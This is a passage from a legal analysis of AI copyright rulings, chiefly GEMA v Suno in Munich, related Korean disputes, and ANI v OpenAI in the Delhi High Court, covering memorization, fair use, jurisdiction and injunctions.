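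A filter can easily find exact matches with a protected song, but it is much harder to decide whether altered lyrics are still recognizable as the original. The Munich injunction requires OpenAI to make that judgment for nine songs, and it is not yet clear whether American developers have to do the same.

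## GEMA v Suno, where a German court applied American fair use law

On 31 July 2026, the Munich chamber that had ruled against OpenAI decided a second case for GEMA, this time against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs from a user's text. Much of the judgment, case number 42 O 763/25, applies the earlier reasoning to music. The new part is the holding that Suno infringed American copyright law by copying six songs in the United States to train its models, and that this was not fair use. The judges ordered Suno to stop. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) calls this the first major European ruling to find that unlicensed training can infringe even when it takes place outside the European Union.

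GEMA sent Suno a warning letter on 17 January 2025 and filed its claim four days later, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). GEMA added the claim about American training in October 2025.

### Six songs and 338 prompts

GEMA's claims covered compositions, meaning melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement, but not lyrics or recordings. One of the six works was "Atemlos durch die Nacht", whose lyrics had featured in the OpenAI case. For "Mambo No. 5 (A Little Bit of...)", GEMA claimed only the chorus, which its writers had built on a riff from an older piece by Pérez Prado.

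Suno did not dispute that it had trained versions 3.5 and 4 of its software on the six works, among millions of complete recordings. It got them from YouTube by stream-ripping, which means saving a stream as a file. To do this, it bypassed a protection called the rolling cipher. According to Munich Regional Court I (2026), each YouTube video has a visible address where people can watch it and a hidden address for the file itself. The rolling cipher is the algorithm that generates the hidden address, and it changes often, which makes downloading difficult.

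GEMA's staff and lawyers gave Suno's software each song's title, complete lyrics and a broad style, such as "Disco, late 70s". They specified nothing about the melody, harmony or rhythm. They entered each song's prompt between 4 and 176 times and gave the court one recording per song.

| Song | Identical prompts | What the judges recognized in Suno's version |
|---|---|---|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | 176 | A nearly identical chorus melody and the build-up across four sections |
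| "Big in Japan" | 124 | The verse melody, almost note for note |
| "Daddy Cool" | 14 | The question in the verse and the answer in the chorus |
| "Forever Young" | 12 | The verse melody, with its descending thirds |
| "Rasputin" | 8 | A folk-like verse followed by a brighter chorus |
| "Mambo No. 5", chorus only | 4 | The repeated two-bar phrase over a two-note bass |

Suno argued that the lyrics had led its software to produce tunes close to the originals, because words largely determine a song's rhythm and stresses. The judges replied that a composer can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance song, with entirely different notes. Their answer is convincing for the melodies, because the lyrics identified the song GEMA wanted but did not supply its music. A close match must therefore have come from training.

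The judges were less careful about repetition. They reasoned that entering the same prompt again does not steer the model, since the input and the weights stay the same. That is correct for each attempt, but repeated attempts give the claimant more results to choose from. Suno's software returns two recordings per prompt, so 338 prompts would have produced 676 recordings. GEMA submitted six, chosen because they showed the infringement most clearly. Selection cannot explain a long melody that matches almost note for note, but the six recordings do not show how often an ordinary user would get such a result. GEMA said it had obtained other infringing versions of the same songs, but it did not submit them.

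"Rasputin" was probably the hardest of the six songs. Part of its verse closely resembles a Turkish folk song, and the melody of Suno's chorus is often lower than the original. The judges still recognized the combination of verse and chorus. They considered themselves average listeners, played all the recordings in court and refused to appoint an expert.

### The infringements in Germany

The judges again held that weights that contain a memorized work are a copy of it. Suno had stored its models on servers in Germany to give users there faster responses, so German law applied to those copies.

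The argument had to be adjusted for music because audio software discards fine detail when it turns a recording into tokens, so a model can hardly retain an exact copy. The judges considered it enough that the model could generate a recognizable version. They also relied on *Bob's Confetti* (Roh et al., 2025), which found that Suno's model could closely reproduce a song's music even from nonsense words that sounded like its lyrics. Suno objected that its weights are too small to hold even 1% of its training data. The judges answered that GEMA had to prove memorization of only six songs.

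#### Why the TDM exception failed

TechnoLlama attributes the failure of Suno's TDM defense mostly to the unlawful source of the recordings and to valid opt-outs. The court instead rejected the defense because memorized copies do not serve data analysis and Suno had no lawful access to the files, having circumvented the rolling cipher.

The judges did not rule on the opt-outs. GEMA had pointed to its own website and to YouTube's robots.txt file and terms of use. Suno replied that GEMA's notice was not machine-readable and that YouTube could not opt out on behalf of composers.

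The finding on access puts Suno in a worse position than OpenAI. Even if a higher court decided that the exception covers memorized works, Suno would still have to show that it got the recordings lawfully. Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company* would not help Suno, because he also excludes works that a developer obtained by getting around technical barriers.

Suno also argued, based on the AI Act, that a developer meets all its obligations under copyright law by publishing the required summary of its training data. The judges rejected this because the summary exists to help rightsholders enforce their rights.

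#### Whether offering the model infringed

Summaries by TechnoLlama and the law firm CMS also disagree about Suno's offer of the model to users, and both are wrong on this point. TechnoLlama reports that the judges rejected the claim that the offer itself infringed, while CMS writes that Suno's outputs infringed the right of making works available to the public.

GEMA relied mainly on the making-available right in § 19a of the German Copyright Act, which applies only if people can access a work at a time of their choosing. That claim failed for both the model and the outputs, because a user who may need 176 attempts cannot get the song whenever they like. GEMA won on its fallback claim under § 15(2), which protects communication to the public more generally, so offering the model did infringe, and the injunction expressly forbids it. English readers may find this hard to follow because ChatGPT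 Is Eating the World's *Unofficial English translation of Munich Regional Court's decision in GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a machine translation made with Google's software, often renders the § 15(2) right as "public performance".

The two findings are in some tension, because it is odd to say that Suno holds "Atemlos" ready for users who cannot call it up when they want it. The judges pointed out that Suno had 2.2 million visitors in one month of 2024, so many people could get a recognizable version even if only one prompt in 176 produced it. This is a good reason to find that the outputs reach a public, but a weaker one for finding that the offer infringes before anyone enters a prompt.

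### How a Munich court came to judge American training

A court outside the defendant's home country can usually rule only on what happened in the court's own country. Transnational Litigation Blog's *German Court Decides U.S. Copyright Claims* explains that an American AI company would therefore seem unlikely to face American copyright claims in a foreign court.

GEMA got around this with a little-noticed rule. Germany has no code on jurisdiction over defendants from outside the European Union. *Muscles from Munich* (Lutzi, 2026) explains that German courts extend to them the rules that determine which local court hears a case. One of these rules is § 131 of the Collecting Societies Act (VGG). Its first paragraph sends a collecting society's infringement claims to the court "in whose district" the infringement happened, or where the infringer is based. Under the second paragraph, if several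 courts could hear claims against the same infringer, the society may bring all the claims before one of those courts.

Suno offered its software in Munich, so the court there could hear the German claims. The judges then used the second paragraph to add the claim about American training, because all the claims were against the same infringer. Suno objected that the paragraph only lets a society choose between courts when German jurisdiction already exists, and cannot create jurisdiction over acts in another country. The judges replied that the wording does not require every infringement to take place in Germany.

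This is the weakest step in the judgment. The rule goes back to a 1962 draft law, which was meant to spare the collecting society a separate lawsuit in each place where a traveling promoter put on unlicensed music. "District" most naturally means the district of a German court, and AI training in America is very different from a traveling promoter's events. The judges' practical argument, that the two sets of claims involve the same parties, songs and models, is better. They also noted that GEMA is based in Germany and mostly represents German authors in the case.

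The rule helps only collecting societies. Reed Smith notes that music publishers and record labels could not use it.

#### Choosing and finding the law

After accepting the claim, the judges had to choose which country's law to apply. Article 8 of the Rome II Regulation, the EU's rules on the law that governs claims outside contracts, points to the law of the country for which the claimant seeks protection. Another provision allows this to be the law of a country outside the Union. GEMA wanted protection in the United States against the training, so the court applied American law to that claim rather than extending German copyright law to America.

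German judges have to establish foreign law themselves, and they may choose how. Suno asked for an expert on American copyright, but the judges chose to do their own research. They read the statute, court decisions and the standard American commentaries, partly in the library of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich.

The court applied American fair use law but used German rules of evidence to establish the facts. Under those rules, it found that Suno's models had memorized the six songs, and it began its fair use analysis from that finding. GEMA did not have the pretrial discovery that would have given an American claimant access to Suno's internal records.

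### The four factors in Munich

Under American law, the claim concerned the recordings Suno downloaded, the converted versions it made for training, and its backups. The judges did not decide whether the model's weights are also a copy under American law. They found that all four fair use factors went against Suno.

**Purpose and character.** The judges accepted that training a music generator can be transformative. But they read *Warhol* as requiring them to examine the particular use of these six songs, and Suno's software had turned the songs into close substitutes that people listen to for the same reasons as the originals. Suno's intent to build a new kind of tool did not matter, because the test is objective. Suno also used the songs commercially, selling subscriptions for $10 or $30 a month. The judges treated its circumvention of the rolling cipher as bad faith.

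**Nature of the works.** Songs are creative works at the core of copyright, and Suno had used their creative elements.

One fair use factor is the amount copied, and Suno copied complete recordings. American courts have sometimes excused complete copying when the public never has access to the copies, for example when a company reverse-engineers software to make a compatible product. The German judges held that this did not apply because the music had been reproduced in a form the public could hear. They also criticized Suno for explaining only why a model needs complete songs, and not why it needed these six. Almost no developer could meet that requirement, because a model trained on millions of songs doesn't need any particular one.

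On market effect, the judges required Suno to show that its use did not harm the market for listening to the songs. They pointed to YouTube tutorials on using Suno to make covers of famous songs, and to a post by a Suno investor who said she now did most of her listening on Suno. GEMA did not rely on lost fees for training data, so the judges did not have to decide whether such fees count.

Suno relied on *Bartz* and *Kadrey*. The German judges distinguished both cases because neither group of authors had shown a model reproducing a substantial part of their books, whereas GEMA had outputs in which six songs were recognizable. This is a fair reading of the two rulings, since both American judges suggested that evidence of infringing outputs could change the result.

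The judges did not discuss *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, although the Delaware trial ruling was already more than a year old and would have supported GEMA.

### Would an American court reason the same way?

#### Judging training by its outputs

An American judge could well accept the main step in the Munich reasoning. Two months after the Munich ruling, the Third Circuit compared the purpose of Ross's copying with the purpose of its finished product, even though Ross's software never showed customers a headnote. GEMA had stronger evidence on this point, because Suno's product supplied versions of the works Suno had copied.

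The result may depend on how broadly the judge defines the use. The Munich judges looked at what happened to six songs. Suno wanted them to consider the training as a whole, and argued that infringing outputs, if any, were extremely rare. In its September 2026 brief supporting OpenAI, the US Justice Department similarly asked courts to judge training and outputs separately. Under that approach, Suno could be liable for its version of "Rasputin" and still win on training.

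The Munich approach addresses the songwriter's main concern, which is what happened to their song. But a developer cannot know whether a training copy is lawful when making it, because that depends on whether the model later memorizes the work. Separate liability for outputs would avoid this problem, but the songwriter would have no remedy for memorized music until someone generated it.

American judges would probably also want better evidence of how often ordinary users get a recognizable song. The Munich judges inferred harm from the number of visitors and the existence of tutorials. TechnoLlama doubts that many people use Suno to hear "Rasputin" when the original is easy to find, and suspects that many AI covers come from users who upload the original recording. In an American case, GEMA could have asked for Suno's records of real prompts, as the publishers suing OpenAI did when they obtained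 access to 20 million conversations.

They also treated the American test of substantial similarity as equivalent to the European test of whether a work is recognizable. The two tests are close, but an American jury would often make part of the comparison, after experts had separated a song's protected elements from those that anyone may use. That separation could help Suno with "Rasputin" because of the folk song.

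#### Bad faith

The Munich judges have less certain legal support for counting the circumvention of the rolling cipher against fair use. They rely on *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), in which a magazine had used a stolen manuscript of former president Gerald Ford's memoirs. The Supreme Court treated the propriety of the magazine's conduct as relevant to the first factor.

The Supreme Court has since said, in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), that skepticism about the role of bad faith in fair use is justified, though it did not settle the question. The Munich judges cite that decision several times on other points but do not mention this passage. They do acknowledge that Judge Chhabria doubted in *Kadrey* whether bad faith matters, and that a well-known article by Judge Pierre Leval points out that authors who lie or steal keep the copyright in their own work.

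The Munich judges found more support in *Bartz*, but overstated it. They wrote that the pirated source of the books prevented Judge Alsup from treating training on them as transformative, when he had only expressed strong doubts on that point.

Whether Suno broke American law by bypassing the cipher is also debatable. The statute forbids circumventing a measure that controls access to a work, but not one that only prevents copying. Suno argued that the cipher only prevents copying, since anyone can listen to the songs on YouTube. The judges cited three American trial-court rulings that treat the cipher as an access control. Even if those rulings are right, circumvention is a separate violation with its own remedies, so an American judge could hold Suno liable for it and still find that the training was fair use.

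None of this would necessarily change the result in Munich. The judges wrote that the first factor already weighed against Suno because of its commercial use and the similar outputs, so their conclusion does not depend on bad faith.

#### An injunction instead of money

To get an injunction from an American court, a claimant who has proved infringement must also show, among other things, that it would suffer irreparable harm and that money would not be enough to compensate it. The Munich judges found both, because past copying cannot be undone and GEMA could not know how many infringing versions Suno's users had generated.

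But GEMA had also offered Suno a license, which suggests that it would have accepted money. The judges answered that a license sets other terms besides the price, such as where and for how long the licensee may use a work. That might not persuade an American court. In *Concord v. Anthropic*, Judge Lee refused a preliminary injunction because money could compensate the music publishers for any harm. The standard for a final injunction is different, but an American court could plausibly have awarded GEMA damages and refused the ban.

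### The orders and their reach

The injunction forbids Suno to do four things without GEMA's consent:

- copy the six works in the United States to train an AI model that generates music;
- store them in the weights of such a model in Germany;
- communicate them to the public in Germany by offering the model or an application that uses it;
- copy altered versions like the six recordings in evidence, or communicate them to the public.

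A breach carries the same penalties as in the OpenAI case. GEMA can enforce each ban before any appeal ends if it puts up €150,000 as security.

Suno must also disclose how it used the works and what it earned from them, and it is liable for damages that the court has yet to calculate. These two orders cover only four of the songs, excluding "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", because one of the three Alphaville members who wrote those two had not signed an agreement with GEMA for the case. German and American law both allow a co-author to seek an injunction without the others. Suno has to pay all the costs.

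The ban on training in the United States appears to go further than the judges' reasoning. They found no fair use because versions 3.5 and 4 had produced recognizable songs. The order refers to those versions as examples of the infringement, but its wording covers training any music model on the six works. Suno could argue that the ban does not apply to a new model that does not memorize the six works, and the judges' analysis would support that argument.

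#### Can GEMA enforce the ban in America?

The order drew immediate criticism in the United States. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Throwing comity to the wind* (2026) called this part of the decision "stunning". Comity is the respect that courts show for the legal authority of other countries. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* notes that the injunction has effect outside Germany. TechnoLlama thinks the fair use analysis is well made but does not expect an American court to enforce the injunction.

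The Munich judges distinguished between deciding a case about foreign conduct and enforcing the decision abroad. They accepted that a country may enforce its judgments only on its own territory, or elsewhere with the other country's consent. GEMA would therefore need an American court's help to stop training in the United States. Most American states have statutes for recognizing foreign judgments, but these generally cover money awards, excluding fines, so GEMA would have a better chance of collecting damages than of enforcing the ban.

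If Suno used "Atemlos" to train another model in the United States, the Munich court could still fine it for violating the ban and try to collect from any assets or income it has in Germany. Suno therefore has some reason to comply if it wants German subscribers, but if it left the German market, it could probably ignore the order unless an American court helped enforce it.

### Suno's defense and the American lawsuits

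Besides disputing the claims, Suno told the court that it had filters to stop users from entering protected lyrics and a procedure for reporting infringing songs. GEMA replied that these measures did not exist when it sued and would not remove anything from the weights. In April 2026, after the hearing, Suno added that it no longer kept any model weights on German servers. The judges disregarded this as too late and noted that only a binding promise, backed by a penalty, removes the risk that an infringer will repeat the infringement. If Suno's statement is true, the ban on storing the songs in Germany will have little effect on it, but the ban on offering the model there remains.

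Music Business Worldwide's *Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany* reported on the day of the judgment that Suno could appeal, and on 13 August SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026) still described the judgment as not final. An appeal would go to the Munich Higher Regional Court, where OpenAI's appeal is already pending. That court would have to consider memorization, fair use, and jurisdiction over foreign training. The trial judges had again declined to refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, although Suno had asked them to.

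GEMA presented the result as a victory under both German and American law. It said in *Court rules in favour of music creators* that AI providers need a license and must pay composers appropriately. The judgment supports that demand when a model memorizes works, but it does not establish that all training on music requires a license in America.

Suno's larger dispute is with the American record companies. Warner settled and licensed its music to Suno in November 2025. When the Munich court ruled, the other two major groups, Universal and Sony, were still suing, and a summary judgment hearing was pending in Massachusetts, according to Reed Smith. The Munich ruling does not bind the American judge.

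The American case also involves a different right, since the record companies own recordings and GEMA sued over compositions. Under American law, the copyright in a recording covers the recorded sounds and does not extend to an imitation, however close. A Suno version of "Rasputin" with newly generated voices and instruments could infringe the composition without infringing the recording. This makes it harder for the record companies to argue, as GEMA did, that infringing outputs make the training unfair. They have to rely more on the copying itself, the harm to their market and the way Suno obtained the files. The dispute over bad faith, which did not decide the case in Munich, could therefore matter more in Massachusetts.

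## The Munich ruling in Korean and Indian disputes

A German judgment does not bind courts in Korea or India, but lawyers there can cite it to show how another court handled the same technology. An Indian news agency cited the Munich ruling against OpenAI, and in July 2026 the Delhi High Court explained why the ruling did not help the agency. In Korea, officials and law firms have discussed the ruling, but no court appears to have relied on it in a judgment.

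### Officials and lawyers in Korea

The Korea Copyright Commission, a public body, published a report on the Munich case in November 2025, and Shin & Kim cite the report in their analysis. On 26 February 2026 the Commission and the culture ministry issued a guide to fair use in AI training. Asia Business Daily's *AI Trained on Millions of Books Avoids Liability* describes the guide as based on foreign court decisions and discusses the Munich ruling alongside *Bartz*, *Kadrey* and *Ross*.

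The newspaper groups the Munich ruling with *Ross* as examples of courts being strict with commercial services that compete with the original works. That is a loose reading, because the Munich judges based their decision on memorization, not competition.

The guide's position on data sources is closer to European law than to the California rulings. It warns that fair use does not protect data that a developer collected by bypassing access restrictions or robots.txt. Judge Chhabria, by contrast, did not think that using pirated sources ruled out fair use by itself.

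AI companies often state in their terms of use that users are responsible for their prompts. The law firm Shin & Kim thinks such a clause would probably not be enough to protect a company from liability for outputs if a Korean court followed the Munich reasoning. The firm also notes that the German right of making works available corresponds to the Korean right of transmission, so a Korean songwriter could bring much the same claim as GEMA.

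### A fair use clause with European elements

Article 35-5 of the Korean Copyright Act allows unlicensed uses that the act's specific exceptions don't cover. It lists four factors that closely follow the American ones, but it also requires that a use not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. European judges know these two conditions from the three-step test.

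A Korean judge could therefore, in one judgment, use the Munich ruling to decide whether a model's weights contain a copy and the American rulings to decide whether fair use excuses it. The Munich court's interpretation of the TDM exception would be less useful, because it depends on the wording of a European provision.

### Books in a state language database

In 2026 a Korean appeal court rejected a fair use defense over books copied into a database that developers use to train AI. The defendants supplied data and were not AI developers. Bizhankook's *National Institute of Korean Language ‘Corpus’ Project Copyright Lawsuit* reports that the institute, a state body, paid the company Woongjin 3.06 billion won to collect texts for a corpus, a database for analyzing language by computer. Woongjin gave the work to a subsidiary, which used books from an e-book business that the group had acquired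 in 2010. Publishers complained that the project had used about 16,000 e-books without permission. Their association reached an agreement in 2023, but 78 rightsholders sued separately for damages.

An appeal panel of the Seoul Central District Court upheld a ruling in their favor, holding that the right to publish a book or sell it electronically does not include the right to turn it into data and supply the data as a separate product. On fair use, the panel accepted that the corpus served the public interest, but noted that Woongjin had worked for profit. The contract had also required Woongjin to get permission from rightsholders and to spend at least 80% of its fee on rights. The judges added that a market for licensing works to AI databases already exists.

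The point about licensing is similar to the Third Circuit's reasoning in *Ross*. The result is stricter than the Munich ruling on dataset preparation, which the Munich judges thought the TDM exception covered in principle. Still, few AI developers have signed a contract that requires them to buy licenses, so a court could easily distinguish their cases from Woongjin's.

The court awarded the rightsholders only about 3.44 million won in total, an average of 44,000 won (roughly $30) each. It multiplied 70% of each e-book's list price by five copies and by the claimant's share in the work, so the sole owner of a book priced at 10,000 won would get 35,000 won. Woongjin decided not to appeal to the Supreme Court.

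### The broadcasters' lawsuits

The first Korean judgment in a dispute between news organizations and an AI developer over training is due on 4 February 2027. The broadcasters KBS, MBC and SBS sued Naver, Korea's largest search company, in January 2025. They accuse it of violating copyright and unfair competition law by training its generative AI on their news without permission.

In its defense, Naver relies on its terms of service and on fair use. At the ninth and last hearing, on 1 December 2026, the two sides argued over how far the terms apply, whether copyright protects the news reports, and how to calculate damages (이, 2026, *지상파 3사·네이버 ‘AI 무단학습’ 소송 내년 2월 선고*). The broadcasters' lawyer asked the judges to examine both defenses strictly, saying that anyone who uses another's work should normally pay for it.

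The Woongjin ruling could help the broadcasters against the first defense because the judges read a grant of rights narrowly, though much depends on the wording of Naver's terms. The ruling is less helpful on damages. The broadcasters estimate their loss at 41 billion to 47.7 billion won, based on what their news costs to produce and on a 2025 study of how to price news for AI. The Woongjin judges started instead from the retail price of a few copies, which would probably produce a much smaller sum.

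The Munich ruling would help the broadcasters most if they could show that Naver's model reproduces their reports. Without such evidence, their case is about copying works for training, which GEMA did not challenge.

On 23 February 2026 the same broadcasters sued OpenAI in the Seoul Central District Court for damages and an injunction. Asia Business Daily's *Terrestrial Big Three File First Copyright Suit Against OpenAI* reports their association's complaint that OpenAI had bought licenses from foreign news organizations but refused to negotiate with them. The newspaper expects OpenAI to argue fair use. It also suggests that the broadcasters must meet the strict standard of harm that a New York court applied when it dismissed a suit by two American news sites in 2024. That suit concerned the removal of copyright notices, and the American standard does not govern a Korean infringement claim.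 Market harm would still matter under the fourth fair use factor.

### *ANI v OpenAI* in Delhi

ANI, one of India's largest news agencies, sued OpenAI in November 2024 over both the training of its models and ChatGPT's answers. On 24 July 2026 Justice Amit Bansal refused an injunction for the duration of the case. His findings are provisional, and the trial is still to come.

#### Why the judge did not follow Munich

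ANI cited the Munich ruling as proof that OpenAI's models memorize and reproduce their training data. In Delhi High Court's *ANI Media Pvt. Ltd. versus Open AI OpCo LLC* (2026), Bansal distinguished the ruling on its facts. The articles in ANI's examples dated from August and September 2024, but the models' training data ended in April 2024 at the latest, so the models could not have memorized them. Bansal thought ChatGPT had probably retrieved the articles from ANI's website, whereas GEMA had switched off web search for its tests. He did not decide whether retrieval can infringe copyright in general, because ANI had not included a claim about retrieval in its written case.

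Bansal also contrasted the prompts in the ANI and Munich cases. ANI had asked what the mother of the Indian javelin thrower Neeraj Chopra told the media about the Pakistani athlete who beat him at the Olympics. ChatGPT mostly paraphrased, so ANI added, "Please try to tell me exactly what she said". ChatGPT then gave a quotation with its own commentary. Bansal called this prompting adversarial, meaning designed to force a particular output, and said that the Munich prompts were not.

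The summary by AZB & Partners (2026), an Indian law firm, emphasizes this contrast, but the contrast is much weaker than the point about dates, because asking for a person's exact words is hardly more manipulative than asking for a chorus. GEMA's lawyers also asked for exact text, and some of them used chatbots they had told to reproduce lyrics in full.

The two courts also differ on how much copying is enough for infringement. Bansal compared each article with ChatGPT's answer as a whole and found no substantial similarity. The Munich judges found infringement in 15 words of "Männer", although the rest of the answer contained invented text. A claimant with such a short passage might lose in Delhi. But Bansal also said infringement requires greater similarity for news than for song lyrics, because reporting facts leaves less room for creativity. An Indian songwriter with evidence like GEMA's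 for the longer lyrics would therefore have a much better case than ANI.

He held that any copyright in the Chopra quotation belonged to the athlete's mother, not to ANI. That may not settle the question, because she spoke in Hindi and ANI wrote the English translation, which copyright can protect separately from the original.

Bansal also quoted an American finding on memorization, from *Kadrey*, that Meta's models could reproduce very little of the plaintiffs' books. The judgment at first attributed the passage to *Bartz*, and the court corrected this three days later. A finding about Meta's models is weak evidence of what OpenAI's models have memorized. Bansal left that question for the trial, and he neither accepted nor rejected the Munich court's view that a model's weights can be a copy.

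#### Training as research

OpenAI admitted that it had stored ANI's works at least temporarily during training. Bansal held that this was reproduction, because Indian law expressly includes electronic storage and does not distinguish between temporary and permanent copies.

OpenAI therefore needed a defense. Indian law allows "fair dealing" for certain listed purposes, one of which is "private or personal use, including research", but it has no open fair use clause. A defendant must show that its use serves one of the listed purposes and is fair.

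Intepat's *ANI vs OpenAI Judgment* explains why Bansal found that OpenAI's use had a listed purpose. He held that a company's use can be private, and that OpenAI's was private because only its models had access to the stored articles. He also held that a machine can carry out research, and that a commercial aim does not rule out the defense.

He declined to adopt the four American factors and asked three questions of his own to decide whether the use was fair. He found that OpenAI had used the articles only for training, that ANI had shown no loss of subscribers or revenue, and that ChatGPT serves the public interest. Geist (2026), in *From CCH to ChatGPT*, points out that the main foreign influence on this part of the judgment was Canadian. In a 2004 case about a law library's photocopying service, Canada's Supreme Court had treated fair dealing as a right of users and accepted that lawyers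 can do research for profit.

Bansal did use *Bartz* when considering how OpenAI obtained the works. He noted that ANI had not accused OpenAI of using pirated copies or getting around a paywall, and that the articles were freely available on ANI's site. His ruling does not decide whether training on pirated books would be fair dealing.

LiveLaw's *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* criticizes Bansal for stretching the word "research". India has no exception for text and data mining, and the article argues that his interpretation in effect created one without Parliament. This is a serious objection, because copying articles to build a commercial product is far from what "private research" usually means. Bansal's answer is that courts should read old statutes in light of new technology. A higher court could accept that argument for the word "research" and still doubt that OpenAI's use was private.

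#### Training on American servers

OpenAI argued that Indian copyright law could not apply to training in the United States. Bansal agreed that the law does not apply abroad, but he treated storage on American servers as the last step in a chain that began when OpenAI accessed articles in India. Otherwise, he reasoned, companies could evade the law by moving that last step to another country. Arul George Scaria, one of the two independent advisers he had appointed, sided with OpenAI on this point, and the other sided with ANI.

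In *GEMA v Suno*, the Munich court applied American law to training in the United States. Bansal instead applied Indian law, which is in principle more favorable to local claimants. If other courts also applied their own countries' laws, a single training run could be subject to the law of every country whose websites appear in the dataset.

Bansal also declined to separate training from outputs, reasoning that the outputs came from training and appeared in India. This is hard to reconcile with his later finding that ANI's examples did not come from training. He might still have had jurisdiction because OpenAI accessed the articles in India, but the outputs before him do not support jurisdiction well.

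#### Licenses and an injunction

ANI had offered OpenAI a license for $7.5 million in October 2024. Bansal took the offer as a sign that money could compensate ANI, which weighed against an injunction. The Munich judges, by contrast, considered their ban proportionate partly because OpenAI could buy a license. The courts were at different stages, however, since the Munich judges had already found infringement.

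Bansal also thought that language models would not be economically viable to develop if training required licenses from many sources. The Indian government is considering a mandatory blanket license, which a committee set up by its industry department proposed in December 2025. AI companies could then train on protected works without asking each owner, but they would have to pay for them. If Parliament adopted the proposal, Indian authors would be paid for training even if a model memorized nothing, but they could not refuse to let their works be used.
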